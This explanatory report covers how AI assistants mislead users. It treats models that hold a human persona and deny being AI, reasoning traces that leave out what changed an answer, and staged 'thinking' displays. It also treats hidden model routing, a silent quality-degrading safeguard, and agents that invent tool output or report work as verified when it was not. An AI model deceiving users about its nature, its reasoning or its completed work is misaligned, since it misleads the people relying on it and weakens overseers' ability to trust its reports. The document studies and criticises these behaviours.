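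Someone who wants to deceive people can instruct a model to pose as human. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 with instructions to keep up a human persona. The researchers put five challenges to each model 20 times, including "Are you a bot?" and an appeal to admit the truth because deceiving people is unethical. None of the models ever admitted to being AI.

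Newer models more often acknowledge being an AI when asked directly. Anthropic (2026) reports its own tests in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's rule is that Claude should never deny being an AI to a user, even when a business building on the model gives it a human persona. In the older set of scenarios, Claude was instructed to play a named professional, such as an asylum lawyer or a fertility counsellor, and a user typically asked directly whether they were talking to a human. Fable 5 acknowledged being an AI in 99% of cases.

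Models had nearly mastered that test, so Anthropic wrote a harder one. The instructions to keep up the persona were stronger, and users rarely asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. Instead, they might ask the "professional" to confirm a qualification, agree to meet in person or recall an earlier conversation that never took place.

| Model | Acknowledged being AI in the harder test |
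|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |

Fable 5 may have avoided the question in some of the other 41% of cases rather than claiming to be human. But real users are more likely to resemble those in the harder test. A person who already believes they are talking to a lawyer has no reason to ask "Are you an AI?" but may well ask where the lawyer qualified. A model that answers with an invented law school has deceived them about something that matters, even if it would have admitted to being an AI if asked directly.

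### The case for courtesy

Providers can fairly object that much of this is only politeness. Few people who read "Sorry for the delay" on a ticket machine think the machine feels regret. Such courtesies are conventions, and they aren't deceptive if nobody takes them literally. Without them, an assistant would seem curt to someone whose father has just fallen ill. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users defend even the chatbot's constant validation as a legitimate therapeutic technique, although about 9% of the discussions it analysed expressed serious concern, for instance that validation reinforces bad decisions.

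There is also little evidence that a warm tone helps people accept advice they would rather not hear. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that flattery made critical information easier to accept. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on style, warmth had no significant effect on people's willingness to repair the relationship, whether the reply flattered or criticised them. People generally trusted the system's integrity more when it flattered them than when it criticised them, but the difference was smaller when both replies were warm. An honest adviser may therefore lose less trust by criticising people warmly, though this effect only just reached statistical significance.

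People can know they are talking to an AI and still be influenced by it, which makes the argument from convention harder to defend. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, participants read the same replies labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. They trusted the "AI" replies less and thought they were worse, but flattery changed their judgements just as much under either label.

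Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested stronger labels in a larger study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. One group saw no label, and another saw a permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with a note that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

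The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, since the margins of error include reductions of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt. People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot, and that feeling may be how the flattery works. Earlier research on flattery between people found that it also kept influencing those who recognised it as insincere.

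None of this shows that anyone took the courtesies literally. People who read "This chatbot is AI, not human" presumably believed it, but the label didn't protect them from a verdict on their own behaviour. The argument from convention covers courtesies such as "I'm so sorry about your dad", but not verdicts. "You're absolutely right" answers a question the user cares about, and people act on the answer. The argument also doesn't cover an invented father or law school, because there is no convention of disregarding such claims.

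A provider can keep an assistant's courtesy and drop the misleading parts of its framing. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's responses, though nobody yet knows whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty. An honest reply to the traveller is easy to write: "I'm sorry about your father. I couldn't open your policy, so please check it before you turn down the voucher."

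## Displays of thinking, effort and control

While the traveller waits for her reply, the screen might show "Reading your policy…", then "Checking exclusions…", then a short account of the assistant's reasoning. Each display implies something about how the assistant reached its answer, so she would have an idea of that process before she read the answer.

| What the user sees | What it implies | When that would be false |
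|---|---|---|
| "Searching your documents" | The search is running now | The search has failed, or the message runs on a timer |
| Words appearing one by one | The model is writing them now | The app is replaying finished text |
| A long pause | The question needs more work | The app is holding back a finished answer |
| A reasoning summary | These considerations led to the answer | Something else decided it |
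| A list of sources | The model read them | It saw only search results |
| A "think longer" setting | The model will do more work | The setting changes nothing |

A display simplifies a real process if it leaves out detail but follows what the software does. For example, "Searching your documents" may appear only while a search is running. A pulsing dot is just decoration while the user waits. "Reading your policy" is false if the assistant never opened the file. An accurate display and a false one can look identical, as with progress bars, so users usually can't tell which they are seeing.

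### From reasoning text to the summary on screen

Many assistants now use reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Users of the leading commercial assistants generally see a summary of it.

A reasoning trace is an incomplete record because it contains the model's words but not the calculations behind them. It can omit something that influenced the answer or include reasons that had no effect on it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research showing that a trace can help a model reach correct answers even if it makes no sense to a reader.

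A second model, typically a cheaper one, shortens the reasoning trace before users see it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the summaries displayed for Claude models were a small fraction of the length of the full text and sometimes misrepresented it. The interface may add a heading such as "Thinking" and an animation. Some chatbots also display statements of intent, such as "I aim to be supportive and non-judgemental". Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, distinguish these statements from reasoning because they describe the chatbot's values, not how it worked out a reply.

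In the traveller's case, the trace might contain "The search returned nothing, so I'll go by typical policies." A summary could shorten this to "Considered cover for a parent's illness," which would be true but would omit the one step she needed to know about.

### Whether reasoning text shows what decided the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the steps in a model's written reasoning match the steps that produced its answer. Researchers can't easily observe the real steps, so they often add something to the prompt that might influence the answer and check whether it appears in the written reasoning. Suppose a model answers B, then switches to C when the question comes with a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The note evidently changed the answer, so it should appear in the written reasoning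 if that reasoning is faithful.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint in this way. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not evidence that a trace is complete. When models were trained further to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

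Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, several from late 2025 or early 2026. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates by model ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79% of hints attributed to a stolen answer key, 54% of those attributed to a professor, and 36% of those that referred to the model's own earlier answer. The two lower rates are more worrying for ordinary users, who often tell an assistant what they or someone else thinks.

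The results don't show that models have become more faithful since Anthropic's study. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 75% in the new test, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Scores also depend on the scoring method. A second method put the overall rate at 82.6% and raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68% to 99%. The exact percentages therefore mean little outside each study, but both studies found that models often leave out what changed their answer.

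Final answers often leave out hints that the trace mentions. A rougher keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that nobody had asked them what influenced their choice. In either case, someone who read only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

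Other tests alter the trace. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several, including cutting the reasoning out, inserting a mistake and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. *Position* (2026) proposes changing whatever is presented as decisive in the trace. For example, if the trace attributes the traveller's cover to clause 4, a tester can delete that clause and ask again. An unchanged answer would suggest that clause 4 was not decisive, unless another clause supported the same conclusion.

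Reasoning text can also mislead by making an answer look better supported than it is. In *DarkBench+* (2026), Liu, Jing and colleagues tested ten reasoning models for two such patterns. "Credibility hijacking" means presenting the thought process so that the answer seems more reliable or authoritative than it is. "Sophistry" means using fallacies or selective evidence in reasoning that looks rigorous. The average rates were 26.7% for credibility hijacking and 27.4% for sophistry, as judged by a majority vote of three models. On the English prompts, credibility hijacking ranged from 4% for Tencent's Hunyuan-T1 to 55% for GLM-Z1-32B.

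These rates come from prompts designed to test for the two patterns, so they don't show how common the patterns are in everyday use. Liu and colleagues also told the models to write out their thinking as part of the reply. The results therefore apply to reasoning written for display and may not hold for the summaries in commercial products.

### How people respond to delays and visible thinking

Even an unexplained pause can make a reply seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 Americans writing or advice tasks to do with GPT-4o. The software withheld each reply until 2, 9 or 20 seconds after the request, while the screen showed a pulsing cursor. On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They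 also found replies more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, but their trust in the information did not change significantly.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five people described using the time productively, which weakens one defence a provider might offer for artificial pauses, that they give users time to reflect. Tan and colleagues warn that such pauses can become "performative deliberation", which leads users to credit the system with reasoning it did not do. They recommend telling users about deliberate pacing or letting them control it.

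Slower replies don't always benefit the provider, either. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 people preferred the virtual agent that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds. People probably expect a spoken conversation to move faster than a typed one.

Cox and colleagues tested the effect of showing text during the wait. They had 234 people describe a habit or a difficult feeling to a chatbot. Two groups saw five seconds of "thinking" before the advice, one about empathy and the other about expertise, while a third group went straight to the advice. The same general prompt produced the advice for everyone, and a separate prompt produced the thinking. On a 100-point scale, the expertise group rated the chatbot 71.6 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 in the group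 that saw no thinking.

The pause may explain some of that difference, since the third group didn't have one. But the content of the display evidently mattered too, because the empathy group rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness about ten points higher than the expertise group did, although both waited equally long. One participant said that seeing the thoughts "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". The displayed thoughts had not guided the advice, so the display depicted a process that did not happen.

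Showing a model's real reasoning can also make people trust it too much. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to predict which job candidates an employer had hired. Participants made their own choice, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and chose again. Some saw only a spinner labelled "AI is thinking", while others saw a brief or extensive version of the model's reasoning.

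In the second half, participants also received each candidate's score for personality fit, the most important factor, and learned that the AI did not have it. Their final choices still agreed with the AI 81.3% of the time with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning, compared with 77.3% with the spinner. The new information improved accuracy by 18.2 points in the spinner group but only 15.0 in the extensive-reasoning group. Some of that gap may reflect better choices in the first half, when following the AI was usually wise. The effects are small, but they show that an honest simplification can lead people to give too little weight to what they know themselves.

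People can believe an AI system is helping them when it does nothing. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues gave people word puzzles and told some of them that a system would adjust the difficulty to help them. No such system existed. In the first experiment, they recruited 369 people and analysed the results of 255. Those who believed the system responded to their errors expected to do better than the control group did, and afterwards thought they had. Describing the system as an AI that read stress from a webcam had no significant effect. The groups' actual scores did not differ significantly.

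The second experiment recruited 100 people and analysed 75, each of whom solved puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam AI. This time the description raised people's expectations. They expected to solve about 24 of 40 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it, and afterwards still felt that they had performed better with it, although they had solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it. This effect was more robust than the effect of the placebo feed controls, perhaps because participants could compare the two conditions directly. A "think longer" setting that changed nothing could have the same effect.

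### Whether a rough summary is better than nothing

Providers have a good reason not to show the whole trace. In Young's tests, the typical trace for a single multiple-choice question ran from about 800 to 3,800 tokens (words or word fragments), depending on the model. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found such text long, repetitive and hard to follow, and some complained that it had no summary. If providers show nothing, however, users can't see when the model has misread the question or relied on a bad assumption. Even a rough summary might reveal such errors and mention influences that the answer leaves out.

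Palod and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on this argument. They gave 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, eight science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them. Each problem came with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong, and the participants had to judge which were correct.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
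|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

A larger difference means people were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't clearly support this, since people accepted wrong answers about as often with the full trace as with nothing. The summary group did slightly better than the group that saw nothing, which fits the argument for summaries. But each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so chance could easily explain a gap of this size. The summary group also did worse than the full-trace group, which counts against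 the claim that raw text is useless to ordinary readers.

The clearest warning comes from the one-sided argument, which another model wrote after the answer existed, so it was not a record of how the first model had worked. In 83% of cases, people said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 64% for the summary and 56.5% for the actual trace. A provider that chose its display by asking users what they found helpful would have picked the one-sided argument, even though it led people to accept more wrong answers than any other display.

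Readers are unlikely to correct a bad summary themselves. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model's reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. They were also poor at noticing missing steps, and a summary leaves out most of the steps.

A larger experiment would provide better evidence if it showed people the same answers with no reasoning, the full trace, an accurate summary or a summary missing an important step. If accurate summaries help, people should reject more wrong answers with them than with no reasoning, without rejecting more correct ones. Comparing the two kinds of summary would show how much harm the omission does. Researchers would also need to check the summaries in real products against the full traces, which outsiders normally can't see.

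*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) describes a planned study that will compare ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning and a structured display. It will test whether people can find a mistaken early assumption and correct the conclusions that depend on it, which is more useful to measure than whether they like a display. However, a display could help people correct a model's stated reasoning even if that reasoning hadn't produced the answer, so the faithfulness tests would still be necessary.

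## Hidden fallbacks

The reply the traveller received came from a weaker model and used general knowledge about insurance instead of her policy, but her screen showed neither substitution. A fallback is a substitute model, data source or method that a product uses when the expected one fails or the provider withholds it. It is hidden if nobody tells the user about it.

Engineers build fallbacks because the alternative is often no answer at all. They were hiding them long before AI, as in the telephone exchange that connected misdialled calls. With AI assistants, the provider may switch to another model or make the same model answer worse. An agent, which is an assistant that uses tools to do tasks such as searching files or running code, may fill a gap with invented data or an untrue report of its work. Providers plan their changes, but an agent can invent a test result without anyone having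 intended it.

### When another model answers

The user picks a model or accepts the default. A router then checks the user's message and, if the message meets some condition, sends it to a different model. That model's reply appears in the same conversation and looks like the others.

OpenAI began doing this for safety reasons in September 2025. Early that month, it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, people using GPT-4o, an older model that many of them liked for its warmth, noticed that the tone of some replies had changed abruptly, with no explanation in the conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained on X that OpenAI was testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the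 router could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. It chose separately for each message, and the switch was temporary.

Turley added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. This was a weak defence, because users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask. The question is also a new message, and since it isn't emotional, the router might send it back to GPT-4o. ChatGPT would then truthfully answer "GPT-4o" but mislead the user about the earlier reply. OpenAI later placed a note under rerouted replies, which avoids both problems.

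The routing itself was defensible, since someone in a crisis may be safer with a model prepared for such conversations. Saying "We switched models because you seem distressed" could embarrass or upset them, but a note can name the model without mentioning the user's emotional state. Without a note, someone who confides in GPT-4o might conclude that it had turned cold because of something they said, much as Facebook users blamed their friends for the algorithm's choices.

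### Detecting a substitution from outside

A model gives varied answers to the same question, so a few odd replies prove little. Researchers compare many. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin send the same prompts to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model it claims to offer. They then test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

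MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, k measures how similar two answers are, and E means the average. If both sets come from the same model, answers should be as similar between the sets as within them, so the result should be close to zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The trusted copy answers "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Two answers from the trusted copy match 68% of the time, two from the service match 50% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. A real tester has only a sample of answers, so they must also work out how often chance would produce a difference that large.

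With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught an altered model about three times in four (its median power was 77.4% across the kinds of alteration the researchers tried). In summer 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the version Meta had published. The 11 companies may not have been cheating, because a company can change a model's answers by, for example, compressing it to save money, and may not think of that as a substitution.

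The method requires a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can't get for closed models such as GPT-4o or Claude. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that tests based only on text were also weak against subtle changes and against providers that substitute another model for only some requests. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to its words works better, but many services don't reveal those probabilities. A safety router would be even harder to detect because it reacts to what a person writes, so a tester whose prompts contain nothing sensitive would never trigger it.

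Benchmarks are a cruder tool, but they work on closed models. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after a suspension, many users were convinced it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking firm took only a day to show that the model was the same. A classifier, a separate program that looks for risky requests, was passing the hardest tasks to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

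Anthropic's policy was to label these fallbacks, so it was not hiding them as OpenAI's router had. But a label on one reply doesn't show how much of a long automated job ran on the weaker model. Anthropic said at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports a fallback in 20.9% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for the same model without the safeguards and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. With the safeguards, Fable 5 lost more than half of its advantage over Opus 4.8, and a programmer who knew only the 5% figure would probably have blamed Fable 5 itself for the weaker results.

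### The silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Silent degradation means deliberately lowering the quality of an answer without telling the user. A classifier flags the request, the provider's software weakens the model's response, and the user receives what looks like a genuine attempt. A label naming the model wouldn't reveal this, because the chosen model did write the answer.

Anthropic announced a safeguard of this kind when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic said its new classifiers covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Opus 4.8 would handle any flagged request, and Anthropic wrote that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

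The 319-page system card described a fourth area that the post did not mention. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to the passage the next day. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting to limit Fable 5's effectiveness for "frontier LLM development", meaning building the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples included designing specialised chips and the infrastructure for training a model across many machines. The company already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it worried about speeding up developers who had weaker safeguards.

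Unlike the other safeguards, this one would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic would alter the request or adjust Fable 5 itself to make its help less effective, rather than have it hand the request to another model. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Those figures are averages, and the safeguard could have affected a much larger share of some organisations' requests. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of their requests. AI developers probably use Claude far more than most customers. If they accounted for 1% of all traffic, the figure would be 3%, still a hundred times the overall rate.

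The launch post is a good example of paltering. Its promise to inform users was true of the three areas it listed, but a reader would naturally conclude that Fable 5 had no hidden safeguards. The post referred readers to the system card for the wider set of safeguards, but few customers would read 319 pages to check the promise for exceptions, and without the card they could not have known there was one.

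### The criticism and the reversal

Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group Fast.ai, focused on power. He argued on X that if Anthropic really wanted to slow the frontier, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Under Anthropic's policy, the leading company would keep advancing while holding others back.

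In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its product and did not make this complaint about the visible safeguards. But he questioned why the company could downgrade biology requests openly and not do the same for AI research. The inconsistency made the hidden safeguard look like a way to protect Anthropic's lead. The hidden safeguard also seemed inconsistent with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which treats giving a watered-down answer while pretending otherwise as dishonest.

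Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets past it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard could be targeted more narrowly, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and that software developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

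The company kept the restriction. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also gave a national-security reason, which was that it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. The article says the original safeguard switched users to a less capable model, but the passage Willison quotes rules this out. The company introduced the switch to Opus 4.8 as part of the remedy.

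Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. According to the changelog at the front, an earlier version described the initial safeguards, and Anthropic has since changed both the safeguards and the description. The changelog doesn't include the original wording, so readers have to find a copy elsewhere to learn what Anthropic first planned. A later section on the model's welfare still mentions that early prototypes of the safeguard caused "repeated reasoning failures". A user who ran into one would have had no obvious way to tell it from an ordinary mistake.

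### Whether hiding a safeguard can be justified

Anthropic makes a serious argument that notices help attackers probe for gaps. An attacker can write hundreds of versions of a forbidden request and keep the ones that go through, and a notice makes this easy by showing which versions failed. To withstand this, the provider has to block a wider range of requests, including many innocent ones. Without a notice, the provider can block a narrower range, so fewer people get a worse answer by mistake.

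Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* (2026), accepts this reasoning but thinks it leaves out the effect on everyone else. Anthropic expected to weaken responses to 0.03% of requests. Mowshowitz argues that if users came to worry about 3% of their requests, that would be much worse than openly downgrading 0.3%. Disclosing the policy but hiding each use of it makes even users it never affects suspicious, just as the warning about automated vehicles' displays reduced trust in accurate displays.

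Hiding the safeguard also makes its mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic deliberately made its visible biology safeguard broad at launch, and most requests related to biology fell back to Opus 4.8. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut these blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while continuing to restrict areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic says that users' reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow its safeguards, but users can't report blocks they don't know about. People outside the company also couldn't have checked its claim that the hidden safeguard made very few mistakes.

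Users also can't tell how much to conclude from a failure. To use invented figures, suppose a researcher thinks an idea for speeding up some software has a 50% chance of being workable and asks Fable 5 to try it. At full strength, the model succeeds with 80% of workable ideas, and a weakened version succeeds with 30%. Neither can make an unworkable idea succeed. If the full model fails, the chance that the idea is workable falls to 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17%. If the weakened model fails, it falls only to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%. A researcher who doesn't know about the safeguard might assume the lower figure and abandon an idea worth another attempt. An outright refusal would have done less harm, because the researcher could have gone straight to another tool.

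Mowshowitz raises a fair objection to the outrage over Fable 5. Every AI company trains its models to avoid or tone down some answers, and users can't see most of this either. One difference is that ordinary training determines what a product can do for everyone, and reviewers can measure the result. Fable 5's hidden safeguard gave selected requests a worse version of a product that had done well in those reviews. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since a model can also learn in training to hold back on certain topics, but a customer who relies on published test results has more reason to feel misled by the safeguard.

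Secrecy would be easiest to justify if a single successful attack could cause a catastrophe. That danger is most obvious with cyberattacks and biological weapons, yet Anthropic had chosen visible safeguards for both, so it is hard to believe that chip design required secrecy. A well-funded competitor might also have noticed the degradation by comparing Fable 5 with other models, although it would have had no unrestricted copy to test against. An individual researcher would have been less likely to notice it.

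### Agents that invent data or report work they haven't done

A hidden fallback often starts when an agent can't open a file, gets no results from a search, or has to run a test that would take a long time. The agent should report the problem, but instead it writes something that looks like the real result, or skips the step, and then presents the job as complete.

Anthropic tests the first part of this with two sets of 500 prompts. In one, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for doing so. In the other, the user refers to something that isn't there, such as a file they forgot to attach. The honest response is to point out the problem. The next table shows how often each model made something up instead.

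| Model | Invented a tool's output | Invented the missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13% | 18% |

Anthropic attributes the results of Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, to a greater inclination than earlier models had to attempt an answer. This led it to answer more factual questions correctly, but also to invent things when it lacked the information it needed. A provider that chose its model by the number of correct answers could therefore end up with one that invents more file contents.

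Anthropic built the tool test from prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had invented results, so the test is unusually hard and these percentages are not everyday rates. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of third-party notes on an earlier system card, reports that Opus 4.6 avoided inventing output only 26% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 35%. These older models often wrote a fake command and a fake result, as if a real program had run. The score for Opus 4.6 is low partly because of how Anthropic selected the prompts, but newer models seem to have improved considerably.

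Anthropic used Claude to find and group problems in 886 sessions in which its staff used a nearly final version of Mythos 5 for ordinary work. In 41 sessions, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in three it invented important details. If 16 in 886 is typical, someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would receive a false completion report about once every three days. The true rate could be higher, because a model searching for these errors may miss some, particularly where the user never noticed anything wrong.

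One employee asked Claude to rebuild a revenue report. Claude checked the structure of the code but did not run it, then described the result as "verified end-to-end". The report failed as soon as the employee ran it. In another session, Claude concluded that a feature for storing passwords and keys could mix up customers' credentials. Claude had opened a test session to investigate but had done nothing in it. When the employee questioned the finding, Claude admitted that its wording implied an observation, "when the truth is *we never looked*".

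People caught these mistakes when they ran the code or doubted the claim. A third mistake took longer to find. Claude was monitoring a new software release and reported "no error signal at all". It had searched for only one type of error while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. The report was accurate for that search, but the employee wanted to know whether the release was working.

### Errors that code turns into data

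An agent can also hide a failure inside the software it writes or uses. Programmers call an error "swallowed" when the program catches it and continues without reporting it, often after substituting a default value. The default then passes into later calculations as though it were real data.

Anthropic gives an example from a test in which models had to analyse a small dataset. Two of its 42 records had no age, but the existing code suppressed the resulting errors and counted both people as zero years old. This produced an average age of 35.24, almost two years lower than the 37.0 it would have been without those records. Readers couldn't tell from the average that anything was wrong, and its two decimal places make it look precise.

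Claude Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user how to reverse the change. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, calling them a "convention", but warned that they lowered the result and offered to remove them. Opus was more helpful, but Mythos 5 also disclosed the fallback, so the user could decide what to do. Mythos 5 did worse when expert chemists tested it. It gave derived quantities with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them from other values or invented them, and the chemists could tell which only by recalculating them.

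Agents can become much more honest about failures. Anthropic asked its models to summarize records of programming work that contained clear problems, such as failed tests or missing features. It had selected records in which the original model had misled the user. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that 4.6% of the new model's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. A summary counted as dishonest if it didn't mention the problems, even when the user had asked only for a general account of the work.

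Asking a model directly also helps, but as with OpenAI's router, a user who suspects nothing won't ask. In another of Anthropic's tests, models came across leaked answers while solving a problem, and the vast majority disclosed this when asked afterwards. But when Mythos 5 was instructed to report any leak in its final answer, it failed to do so about 25% of the time.

A provider can check some of these claims without relying on the model's honesty. The software around an agent normally records which commands it ran. If the agent writes "all tests passed" and the record shows no test run, the provider can block the sentence or add a correction. This would have caught the empty session in the credentials case but not the release report, because Claude did run a search for that report, though it was too narrow.

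### What a useful notice contains

Anthropic's visible fallback for Fable 5 is a helpful comparison because it also gives users a weaker answer than they asked for. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. They can return to Fable 5, edit the message and try again, or report a mistake. If they turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation until they choose what to do.

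| Fallback | What the user is likely to believe | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Another model answers, unannounced | The chosen model wrote this | Ask, if they suspect a switch |
| The same model answers worse | This is the model's best attempt | Very little, since it looks like an ordinary limitation |
| An agent invents a result | It read the file or ran the test | Repeat the work to find out |
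| A labelled switch to Opus | Opus wrote this because a safeguard intervened | Switch back, rephrase, report an error or go elsewhere |

Most people need more than a model's name. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* argues that users need to know what happened, why, and how it affects their evaluation of the model. They also need to know what to do next. The traveller would have learned almost nothing from "Answered by a backup model." A more useful message would be "I couldn't open your policy, so this is based on typical travel insurance. Check the exclusions before you refuse the voucher." It explains what failed, what replaced it and what she should do, and it leaves out the router, which she doesn't need to know about.

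A notice can explain a fallback in general terms. "This request was flagged as cybersecurity" lets an innocent user recognise a mistake without revealing exactly which words triggered it, although any notice gives an attacker some information. The notice should also make clear when the user's own message may not be the cause. Anthropic's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page that the user never saw can trigger a switch. A fallback can also affect what the user pays, because Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable 5 has produced any answer, and charges separately for the reply from Opus.

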